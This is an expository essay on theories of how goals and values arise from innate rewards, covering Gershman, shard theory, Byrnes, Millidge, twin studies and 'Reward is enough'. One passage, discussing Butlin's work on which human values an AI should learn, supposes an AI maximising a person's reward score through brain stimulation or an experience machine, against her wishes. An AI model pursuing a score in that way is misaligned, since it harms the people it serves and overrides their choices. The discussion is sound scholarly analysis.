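Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks where goals come from when nobody supplies them. He proposes that agents choose goals with a "subjective function", a rule that scores possible goals based on the agent's own state, including what it has learned. His main candidate is expected prediction error, the total prediction error the agent can expect while pursuing a goal.

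Adding up these errors with the right discounts cancels the estimates for all the situations in between and leaves a simple result:

expected prediction error = actual value of pursuing the goal − agent's current estimate of that value

Suppose a pianist is choosing between three pieces, and playing a piece well has a value of 1. She has mastered the waltz, and its actual value and her estimate are both 0.9, so the expected error is zero. The concerto is far beyond her, and both numbers are 0.05, so the expected error is again zero. She has only just started the sonata, and she estimates its value at 0.2 when it is actually 0.6. The expected error is 0.4, so she practises the sonata, whereas an agent that only maximised value would keep playing the waltz.

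Gershman wanted a rule that an agent couldn't exploit by fooling itself. If people can choose their own goals, they could, for example, choose to be thrilled by breathing. Under his rule this trick would soon stop working, because a fully expected thrill produces no prediction error.

Some of his best evidence comes from children's play. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds saw pencils fixed to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. When an adult asked for a pencil, most children took an easy one. When the adult made it a game, they tended to jump for a high one. In another experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children who were told to fetch the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral. Adults do similar things, such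 as the Briton who holds a world record for visiting 46,495 pubs.

Gershman's rule also fits evidence that people prefer tasks at which they are improving, and that they like their pay to rise over time even when a falling sequence would give them more in total. However, it fits some findings only with extra assumptions. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid the genetic test, which Gershman explains by supposing that their estimates are too optimistic and that they expect bad surprises. Pigeons prefer a light that signals whether food is coming, even when choosing it halves their food, and he explains this by supposing that their estimates are too pessimistic. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to measure the estimates before seeing the choices.

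The rule also does little to explain the burning house. It is better at explaining why people take up new goals than why they stay loyal to old ones, and a mother's love for her son doesn't depend on whether he turns out better than she expected. Gershman allows agents to give some weight to value itself, but this doesn't explain why her son's safety has so much value. His agents would get bored of an experience machine that was merely pleasant, though they might not get bored of one that kept exceeding their expectations.

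### Whether reward chooses the goals

Someone who thinks reward explains behavior can accept that people pursue goals and still argue that innate reward determines which goals they adopt. Gershman's rule may be an example, since its fixed preference for pleasant surprises is arguably an innate reward function applied to goals rather than to things like food. Gershman acknowledges that any agent of the kind he proposes can also be described as an ordinary reward learner with one fixed reward function, if the agent's internal state is counted as part of its situation. He prefers his version because it is easier to compute with and seems closer to human psychology.

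In a 2018 article that *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes at length, Carruthers similarly suggests that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling, may be the ultimate source of decisions to adopt new goals. Valence would serve as a common currency for comparing options as different as a holiday and a new roof. One piece of evidence is that the painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, which suggests that all three use the same system. But Carruthers also says that a goal, once adopted, can guide behaviour without support from feelings. A person might choose a goal by how it feels and then pursue it even when it doesn't feel good.

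The same behaviour can fit either description, so experiments have to interfere with how goals are chosen. Gershman suggests testing whether dopamine helps to cause the choice of goals, for example by stimulating dopamine neurons in animals. If stimulating these neurons while a rat was considering a new task made it more likely to take up that task, reward signals would influence the choice of goals as well as learning how to reach them. To support Gershman's view in particular, the rat would also have to prefer tasks it expected to get better at over equally rewarding tasks it had mastered.

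The best evidence for Sloman's view would be a motive that appeared normally in young animals whose reward signals had been blocked by drugs from the start. If the motive didn't appear, the result would be hard to interpret, because rats without dopamine don't even eat on their own. With people, researchers could repeat the experiments on abstract patterns but let participants choose their own goals in private, with nobody to please. If the patterns then stopped working as rewards, much of their earlier effect probably came from approval.

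### Which human values an AI should learn

The difference between reward and goals also matters to people who want AI systems to serve human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems learn what individual people value and act on it. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin points out that people value things in several ways and asks which of these an AI should learn. For example, it could learn a person's desires and beliefs about what is good, or her reward function.

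Butlin sees some reasons to favour the reward function. It describes a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that she learned all her other values from it and would have learned different ones in other circumstances. A life that scored highly on it would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little pain. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers argue, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

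However, an AI might be able to produce a high score in ways that nobody would choose. On one understanding of reward learning, the learner is only part of the brain, and reward is a signal that this part receives. Brain stimulation could then give someone a highly rewarding life, and so could an experience machine if reward is the same as pleasure. Butlin also doubts that each person has a single reward function to learn, because the brain seems to use several systems for learning values, which may not all score events the same way.

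Butlin lists particular friendships among the things people have to learn to value. An AI that served only a woman's reward function would therefore have no reason to protect her oldest friendship if it could find her new friends whose company was just as rewarding. An AI that served her desires would protect the friendship, but it would also have to deal with desires that are based on mistakes, or that she wishes she didn't have.

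## How adult values might grow from innate rewards

People have to learn to value honesty or an old friendship, since newborns care about neither. Suppose a cashier gives a woman £10 too much change, and she hands it back even though she could use the money and nobody would ever know. Several theorists have tried to explain how values like hers develop from the rewards people are born with. They disagree mainly about how much those innate rewards still matter in adulthood.

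### Motives that outlive their origin

The oldest of these explanations is Gordon Allport's functional autonomy, the idea that a motive can outlast the need that produced it. As a girl, the woman may have told the truth to avoid a scolding. Now she would feel bad about keeping the money even though nobody is going to scold her. Allport describes a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money, and a mother who never wanted her child and at first looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law. Over years of caring for him, she comes to love him, and she stands by him even if he becomes a criminal.

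Allport also collected experiments in which rats kept up a habit after they were full, as Balleine's rats did decades later. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats began to scratch and clean them. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but these rats still cleaned themselves more than untreated rats did. When experimenters interrupted people during a trivial task, the people tried to go back to it, even against considerable opposition.

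Habit could explain most of the animal results, but not the woman's honesty. Unlike the commuter who drove to his old office, she would not be annoyed to notice what she had done. The interrupted tasks are better evidence, because people seemed to want to finish them. But Allport says little about how a means turns into an end. He follows the psychologist Robert Woodworth in suggesting that the steps towards a goal can become motives in their own right, but this doesn't explain why only some steps do.

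### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a mechanism they called shard theory. They assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random and that the brain then learns in two ways at once. It builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its mistakes. It also strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before a reward.

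The main example is a baby who learns to like juice. Her genes have built a simple circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to grab a pouch of juice in front of her and takes a sip. The reward strengthens the reaction that led to the sip, which is roughly to reach for any pouch in the middle of her view. At this stage she has only a reflex, so a pouch behind her has no effect on what she does.

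Meanwhile, learning to predict has given her a rough model of the room, and she can now keep track of a pouch she can't see. She happens to turn round, the old reflex takes over, and she drinks. This time the reward also strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. Later she learns to predict the results of her movements, and reward strengthens her first attempts at planning in the same way. By then she has a collection of reactions and habits of thought that favour plans leading to juice. Pope and Turner call such a collection a shard. A person has many shards, and the situation determines which are active.

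Reward strengthens the baby's thoughts about juice because those thoughts led to the sip. She wasn't thinking about her sugar circuit, so she doesn't learn to want that circuit to fire. According to Pope and Turner, this is why an adult who loves juice might refuse a wire that would stimulate the circuit directly, much as people refuse the experience machine.

Honesty could develop in a similar way. Suppose a girl admits she broke a cup, and her father smiles and hugs her. If smiles trigger an innate reward, her brain strengthens the thoughts that led her to own up. After many such episodes, she has a shard that inclines her to tell the truth, most strongly in situations like the ones where it formed. She will therefore return £10 of extra change to a cashier standing in front of her, but she might not report it if a website refunds her £10 too much.

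Pope and Turner use past rewards to explain why most people would probably ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. They argue that most of the rewards people get for helping children come face to face. However, Pope and Turner already knew about this pattern when they explained it. To show that their theory can't explain just anything, they invent the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and point out that no history of reward would produce this effect. But researchers seldom know what rewarded a person in childhood, so they can usually imagine a history that would explain a real behaviour.

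Shard theory also leaves deliberate thought largely unexplained. A man may reach for a carton of juice in the office fridge and then stop because he remembers that it belongs to a colleague. Past rewards affect what people notice. In a 2016 study by Brian Anderson and colleagues, coloured circles that had earlier earned people money drew their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But people can also direct their attention according to a plan, which may come from something they read that morning. Pope and Turner allow for some planning, as when a shopper stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. They leave moral reasoning, imitation and culture for later work, although children are taught that lying is wrong long before they have much reason to lie.

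They also admit that they don't understand how the brain produces embarrassment. Someone who sends a drunken text may cringe the next morning and be less likely to do it again, but genes can't contain a detector for embarrassing texts. Honesty probably depends on similar feelings, such as guilt and shame.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes tries to explain where such feelings come from. He divides the brain into two subsystems, according to whether a region has to learn what it does. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and its output is mostly useless at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It controls reflexes and sends the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks squirrels and people learn in broadly similar ways but become interested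 in different things because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewards social status.

Genes can't locate a learned concept such as a hawk, so the steering subsystem needs its own senses. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape growing larger overhead and connects directly to a circuit that makes them run.

Counts of cell types fit this division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review several recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes are active. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The learning regions mostly repeat the same circuits, so a region with many more neurons has only a few more types. In the steering regions, the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons.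 Chen and Macosko think this is because each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for example, uses dozens of muscles in a fixed order, which the brain has to coordinate with breathing.

The atlases agree with one another, but Chen and Macosko took the idea of two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for helping with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for him. The counts also don't show what the cells do, and many of the cells may control breathing or temperature. Electrical stimulation is more direct evidence about feelings. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrodes in the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. But these cases don't explain how a person comes to feel ashamed of a particular thing, such as a lie.

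Byrnes's answer, as described in an article in the magazine Asterisk, is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce tears or goosebumps. Connections that help it predict correctly survive, and the others weaken.

Suppose a girl lies about the broken cup, and her mother finds out and shouts at her, which triggers innate distress. The assessor that predicts distress adjusts its connections, and after several such episodes it predicts distress when the neurons involved in thinking about deceiving someone are active. This prediction can set off some of the distress itself. Thirty years later, the woman in the shop imagines keeping the £10 and feels a moment of dread, although her brainstem has no concept of money or honesty.

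Some animal evidence supports parts of this theory. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these responses. So a reward signal can depend on a comparison inside the brain as well as on events outside it. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of its learning centre, as you would expect if a brain trained many assessors separately. Neither finding shows that people come to dread lying in this way, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

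Byrnes also claims that all motives, including admirable ones, ultimately come from the steering subsystem. Curiosity is a difficult case, because it might arise from how the cortex is organised. Byrnes answers that some circuit must still turn what happens in the cortex into reward. He would usually count that circuit as part of the steering subsystem, but admits the choice is a little arbitrary.

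### Values from language and culture

Beren Millidge thinks people learn most of their values as concepts from the language and culture around them, and that these values are only loosely tied to primary rewards. A child learns what "honest" means partly by learning to predict what people will say. People who talk about honesty also tend to talk about trust and being good, so her brain represents these ideas in similar ways. Another part of her brain learns which ideas lead to reward, and it gives similar scores to similar ideas. If being good has a high score, honesty gets one too, even if nobody has rewarded her for telling the truth.

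Millidge thinks propaganda works the same way. A listener who hears two ideas together often enough begins to represent them as similar, and approval of one spreads to the other. This could explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to be correlated.

In Millidge's account, hunger and cold still control people who suffer from them, but most people in rich countries seldom do. Without a strong primary reward to pursue, a person asks what she should do, and her culture has usually supplied an answer. In the shop, the woman thinks of what an honest person would do and does it. Her cortex can also influence her reward signals, so acting honestly may become rewarding in itself. This account easily explains how someone can read a book about factory farming and give up meat within a week, before any new reward has had time to change her tastes.

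Byrnes objects to giving words a special role. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one without the other, as when someone admires a cool head without liking cool soup. Some people also find it hard to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in general, which he thinks mostly match the concepts of language. This broader definition makes his theory more plausible but harder to distinguish from Byrnes's, since in both, reward becomes attached to concepts the cortex has learned.

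Byrnes and Millidge still disagree about how much innate reward matters in a comfortable life. Byrnes thinks impressing a friend is as much a primary reward as eating, so a person with a full stomach still has strong innate motives. Millidge agrees that status is rewarding in itself, but points out that culture determines how people get it. In one community a man may win his neighbours' respect by paying his debts, and in another by cheating the tax office.

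Byrnes's best argument is based on people who feel little guilt or sympathy. He says he has known a few who understood language and other people very well. Such people have learned the same concepts as everyone else and can explain what honour requires, but they don't care about it. His evidence is informal, but if he is right, learning the concept of honesty is not enough to make someone value it.

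### The argument from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Other studies have found genetic influences on political views, religious belief and attitudes to dishonesty.

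Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to differences in their genes. A figure of 49 per cent doesn't mean that genes supply about half of any one person's honesty. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

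If scores for honesty correlate at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, the estimate is 0.4, or 40 per cent.

This method can exaggerate the role of genes. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out that they count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. Suppose a gene makes children more truthful, but only if their parents praise them for owning up. Identical twins share both the gene and the parents, so they turn out alike, and the formula counts the whole effect as genetic.

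Even a much lower figure would mean that genes influence values, which is consistent with shard theory. One of its developers expects genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Genes might change how strong each innate reward is or how quickly parts of the cortex learn. Turner's example is mathematical ability, which is heritable even though humans probably never evolved a circuit for it.

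Miller also cites evidence that genes affect wiring throughout the cortex. Byrnes, who shares the assumption of a random start, replies that only the fine connections start out random and that genes determine the large-scale layout, much as an engineer decides how to connect the layers of an artificial neural network before training it.

Miller's argument about age is harder to answer. Heritability often rises as people grow up. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. If genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall with age.

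In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that genes predict personality and that, short of abuse or neglect, parenting has little lasting effect on it. He also believes that people develop their goals through reinforcement learning during their lives. He argues that these beliefs are compatible because the learning continues into adulthood. Adults move, change jobs and fall in love, so they try many ways of living and tend to keep those that suit their own reward function. Innate differences in reward can therefore have more influence at forty than at ten.

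Parents have limited control over reward, even while their children are young. They can praise a boy for obeying, but they can't see his thoughts, so they can't reward the obedient ones. If he enjoys defiant thoughts, that enjoyment rewards him whenever he has one. Byrnes accepts that some things learned in childhood last, such as regional accents and certain phobias.

### If the innate rewards changed

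To compare the theories, imagine two sisters, Ana and Beth, with the same upbringing. Ana has ordinary innate rewards, but Beth gets no reward from smiles, praise or other people's approval. In one version Beth has been like this since birth, and in another she was like Ana until she turned forty. Only Byrnes discusses anything close to this case, but the other theories also imply predictions about it.

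| Theory | Beth's rewards differ from birth | Beth's rewards change at forty |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | She is honest only where honesty has brought her other rewards, such as treats | Her honesty may last if she avoids situations that would weaken it |
| Byrnes | She understands honesty but cares less about it, and the sisters grow further apart after leaving home | Her honesty gradually fades as she keeps learning |
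| Millidge | She is mostly as honest as Ana, except when a lie would bring a strong primary reward | Her honesty hardly changes |
| Allport | She becomes honest only if some other need gets the motive started | Her honesty doesn't change |

Siblings have similar upbringings and partly different genes, and they often become very different adults. This fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is weaker evidence against Millidge than it seems. Twin studies explain differences between people in the same society, so they can't detect values that nearly everyone there has learned. If a whole country came to value honesty because of its schools and stories, the heritability of honesty could still be high.

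Siblings also differ in more than their rewards. A comment on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gives the example of someone whose genes make them small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to them, so they may learn to be more fearful than a stronger sibling with the same reward function.

Experiments on animals could separate these causes. Researchers could disable a circuit that makes company rewarding, in some rats as newborns and in others only after they had grown up. They would raise the first group with normal littermates. If the second group kept seeking company for months after the change, that would support Allport. If they gradually lost interest, that would support Byrnes's view that values continue to depend on reward.

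## Approval and sympathy as innate rewards

An experiment that disables the circuit for enjoying company can only work if such a circuit exists. Hull's followers would have doubted that it does, because they traced a baby's love for its mother, and any later wish for praise, to needs like hunger. If they were right, the woman's honesty in returning the £10 ultimately stems from her needs for food and safety. Byrnes thinks instead that approval is a primary reward, like eating.

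### Cloth mothers and lonely mice

Harlow gave each of eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent about 15 hours a day clinging to the cloth mother, and no monkey spent more than an hour or two on the wire one. The monkeys that fed from the wire mother lost interest in it as they grew, although every meal should have strengthened its link with relief from hunger. When Harlow frightened the infants with a toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

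So the attachment did not come from food. But a cloth-covered cylinder offers little companionship, and the monkeys may have found only soft touch rewarding. Love for a particular mother could then develop because she provides touch, much as Hull's followers thought it developed because she provides milk. Monkeys raised with only a cloth mother later had trouble mating and caring for their young, so a living mother and playmates must provide something that cloth does not.

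Newer evidence suggests that mammals have a need for company that works somewhat like hunger. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus of mice. One group is active while a mouse is alone, and the other when it rejoins its companions. Switching these cells on or off changed how much company the mice sought. Mice that had spent several days alone sought extra contact afterwards, as a hungry animal eats more. Seeing, hearing and smelling other mice through a barrier did not satisfy them, because they needed touch. Keramati and Gutkin had struggled to fit company into a theory of setpoints, but these neurons suggest that the brain may regulate social contact after all.

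People show a similar pattern. Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues reported in 2020 that after ten hours alone, volunteers' midbrains responded more strongly to pictures of people enjoying themselves together. After ten hours without food, the same region responded more strongly to pictures of food. But adults have had decades to learn the benefits of company, so this result doesn't show that the craving is innate. Wanting company is also different from wanting to be admired, since a mouse can satisfy its need for company by huddling with others that have no opinion of it.

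### Byrnes's proposed circuit

The symbol grounding problem is severe for an innate approval reward. If a friend tells you that a colleague finds you charming, you may feel pleased, but genes can't contain a detector for that sentence. Byrnes proposed a solution in 2024 and revised it in a 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

Suppose the structural engineer sees her manager come in looking worried. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face, voice or walk and switch on a signal that means, roughly, that she is thinking of another person. Learned predictors can also switch it on, so the signal can occur when she merely remembers him.

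The signal then briefly turns her attention away from her own body. The parts of her cortex that represent feelings no longer have to match her heartbeat and stomach, so they shift to fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about her manager. For a fraction of a second, they represent how he seems to feel, and a predictor that has learned to recognize her own distress responds to his.

This predictor must learn only while she is attending to her own body. If it learned all the time, it would learn that her manager's worry usually comes without worry in her own body, and it would stop responding to him. She also needs a separate predictor for how he affects her. If talking to him is usually stressful, she can then tense up when he walks in smiling and still register that he is happy.

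Her brain now has a signal for how the other person seems to feel, and two other quantities turn it into reward. One is whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy, which sets the sign. The other is the jump in her physiological arousal when she notices him, which tracks how much seems to be at stake and sets the size. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple product captures the idea:

reward = friend or enemy × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

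With made-up numbers, it works like this:

| Person | Friend (+1) or enemy (−1) | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented neighbour | +1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Contented manager | +1 | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| Worried manager | +1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| Worried rival | −1 | 2 | −2 | +4 |

The engineer likes her neighbour and her manager equally, but her manager's moods affect her three times as much. Her rival's distress pleases her.

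Experiments support the first step best. Newborns follow a simple drawing of a face further with their eyes than a scrambled one, and they look longer at a face whose eyes meet theirs, so some detectors for people are probably innate.

Some evidence also suggests that friendship affects the response to another person's pain. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a money game with two actors, one fair and one unfair, then watch both receive painful shocks. Brain areas that respond to a person's own pain also responded when the fair player got a shock. In men, the response to the unfair player's pain was much weaker, and an area linked with reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. Women did not show this reversal, and we can't tell from the study whether it is innate or learned.

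Rats also help selectively. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2014 study by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, since rats might simply find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

The rest is conjecture. Nobody has found the cells that would represent friend and enemy, or those that would signal "I am thinking of another person". Byrnes suggests looking for the second group by tracing where the brainstem's face detectors send their output. He is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the brief simulation, and much less confident about the reward circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best".

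Beren Millidge thinks empathy needs no special circuit. He argues that the brain learns which situations are good or bad for itself, and that another person's situation is similar enough to trigger the same response. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Children would soon learn that they feel no pain when someone else stubs a toe. This is a good objection if the learned response has to keep predicting the child's own pain, and it is why Byrnes's circuit switches learning off at the moment when the response would otherwise be unlearned.

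### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. People get sympathy reward from thinking that someone they like feels good, and approval reward from thinking that someone they like feels good about them. The sign changes with enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and enjoy provoking an enemy who is paying attention to them.

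Byrnes argues that the circuit behind sympathy can also explain the desire for approval, without a second circuit to detect what the other person is thinking about. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. A child whose circuit fires mostly at such moments will learn to want people to be pleased with her, and not just to want them to be pleased.

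The same circuit could therefore produce people who care about different things. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would care more about admiration than about others' welfare. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people notice others readily but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, so they develop ordinary compassion but less desire for admiration. He hasn't tested either prediction.

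Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions seem important, including a boss they only mildly like, and by June 2026 he had withdrawn most of an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. Both versions rest largely on everyday experience. Either can explain why his nine-year-old son longs to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

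Sympathy reward doesn't always make people kind. A man who feels bad when he sees a beggar can get rid of the feeling by giving the beggar money or by crossing the road. He can also tell himself that the beggar is doing fine, or come to see him as an enemy. Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why people ever keep looking, and part of his answer is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

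The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy alone would motivate someone to put an unhappy friend into Nozick's experience machine against her will, because she would feel wonderful there. Approval reward discourages this, since she would be horrified by the plan, and Byrnes thinks it is usually stronger. If he is right, we respect other people's choices more because we want their good opinion than because we want them to be happy.

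### Pride when nobody is watching

Byrnes thinks people can get approval reward from a thought alone, and he uses spiders to explain why a brain would work this way. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would gradually learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Evolution could avoid this by letting learned predictors trigger the reward system. The thought of a hidden spider would then keep producing real punishment, so the fear would last.

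The same arrangement would let a person feel some of the pleasure of approval by imagining it. Imagined approval is much less pleasant than a real compliment, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks this is much of what we call pride.

This could explain why the woman in the shop returns the £10 even though nobody would know. When she thinks of keeping it, she briefly sees herself as a friend would see her, and the thought feels bad. Her belief that nobody will find out doesn't cancel the feeling, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside may still be nervous. But the feeling might be weak, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it always outweighs the temptation.

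Byrnes explains wishes about one's own wishes in a similar way. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. When he thinks about a book, the thought appeals to him because he enjoys reading. When he thinks of himself as someone who reads, he also pictures how that person looks to others. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, he will wish he wanted to walk more, and he'll call his reading a bad habit. If his friends were bookish, he would instead fault himself for being restless. If Byrnes is right, a man who changes his friends should also change which desires he wants to have, even while the desires themselves stay the same.

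Approval reward less easily explains why people punish those who break rules. Punishing cheats shows one's friends that one values honesty only once such punishment is normal, so the first people to do it must have had another reason. Byrnes suggests that people first got angry with those who made life worse for them. Others then learned to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and people began to show anger to win approval.

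Other researchers think that people have mental machinery specifically for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this as a set of mechanisms for learning the rules of one's community, obeying them and punishing people who don't. On this view, the woman could return the money because that is the rule, without thinking about how she looks. If Byrnes is right, people who care little for anyone's good opinion should be less inclined to follow harmless but arbitrary rules in private, but if they have a separate norm system, they might follow such rules as strictly as anyone.

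### Whether pride carries long plans

Byrnes makes a bolder claim about planning. An eighteen-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't easily explain this, because it discounts future rewards. A career 15 years away would keep at least half its value today only if the discount were no more than about one part in 8,000 per day. The student has also never been a doctor, so she has no past reward from being one to learn from.

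Byrnes concludes that something must be rewarding her now, and he thinks it is almost always approval. She tells her friends about her plan, or imagines telling them, and feels proud. He says the same of someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He also mentions "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Outsiders often suspect that the donor wants the money or status. Byrnes thinks the practice spread because a community grew up that admired it. But that community also gave people arguments and practical advice, so its growth is weak evidence that approval kept them motivated.

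Byrnes is right that a distant career can't move anyone unless something about it has an effect today, but that something could be the thought of the career itself. When the student imagines setting a child's broken arm, the idea may appeal to her directly, as Carruthers's account of imagined options would suggest. Byrnes's own theory allows this, because if thoughts can trigger reward, the imagined child's relief could produce sympathy reward without anybody admiring the doctor. He also accepts that a hungry man will drive to a restaurant with the meal in mind, even if embarrassed to be going. The thought of a result can therefore motivate a plan that takes an hour, and Byrnes needs to explain why it usually can't motivate one that takes 15 years.

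Some evidence suggests that imagining the future can motivate people. In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel asked people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. Reminding them of something they had planned for around the later date, such as a holiday, made them more willing to wait. The reminders didn't mention what anyone else would think. But waiting for money is much easier than training for 15 years, and people may need pride most when the work is dull and the result is far away.

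Byrnes suspects that psychopathy stems from unusually low physiological arousal. Since arousal multiplies the social rewards but not hunger, a psychopath would enjoy food normally but feel little sympathy or pride. An experiment by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) partly fits this. Offenders with psychopathy watched films of hands hurting or caressing each other, and their brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked the offenders to empathise, much of the difference disappeared. They seem able to simulate another person's feelings but don't do so automatically.

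If long plans depend on pride, psychopaths should be bad at them, and the standard checklist for psychopathy does include a lack of realistic long-term goals. But this evidence is partly circular, because the checklist helps determine who counts as a psychopath. Low arousal alone could also make people bored and impulsive. And Byrnes considers a former boss of his a high-functioning sociopath, yet that boss became head of research at a major American university. At least some people with little approval reward can apparently pursue a career for decades.

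Solitary work is even harder to interpret. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. He may have been imagining his colleagues' amazement, or he may just have wanted to know how the proof went. Byrnes noticed that he likes to reread his essays after someone important praises them, and eventually decided he was picturing that person reading along. If an imagined audience can be faint enough to overlook for years, people's reports about whether they have one are weak evidence.

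A more informative test would change what people can be proud of. Researchers could follow students who have the same ambition but whose friends come to admire it or mock it. If students are motivated by approval, those whose friends mock the ambition should study less, unless they find other people to impress. If students are motivated by the career they imagine, the mocked students should keep studying as long as they can still picture the work and like what they see.

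Either account could explain why the engineer works late. She may be picturing an old professor nodding at her thoroughness, or a lorry crossing the bridge safely.

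## How much of human thought reward accounts for

The engineer must be able to picture things, whether an old professor or a lorry crossing safely, and to work out what load the bridge will bear. Some AI researchers claim that reward can explain these abilities as well as her reasons for using them.

### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

The best-known version of this claim comes from Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*. All four researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind, and one of them was Richard Sutton, who had proposed the reward hypothesis. That earlier hypothesis is about how to describe goals, while this one is about the abilities an agent gains by pursuing a goal. The argument has four steps:

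- An agent's goal is to collect as much of a single reward as it can over time.
- The natural world is so varied that collecting a lot of almost any reward takes perception, memory, planning and many other abilities.
- An agent that collects as much reward as possible must therefore have those abilities.
- A good enough learner in such a world will acquire them by trial and error.

To keep its hunger low, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about their location. Silver and colleagues think abilities exist because they serve goals like this. An animal can tell crocodiles from logs, for instance, because crocodiles eat animals that can't.

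Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It found new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, although it was never rewarded specifically for either. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, while a squirrel that buries its nuts in the wrong place may starve before it can try again. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything. They don't guarantee how quickly a learner would acquire the rest, and they call the fourth step a conjecture.

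The third step is close to true by definition. If a task can't be done well without memory, anything that does it well has a memory. The demands of the task explain why memory is needed but not how it arose, just as the weight of lorries explains why a bridge has strong beams but not how the engineer came to understand beams.

### Which reward

Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would produce intelligence, so they don't specify one. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and found a company.

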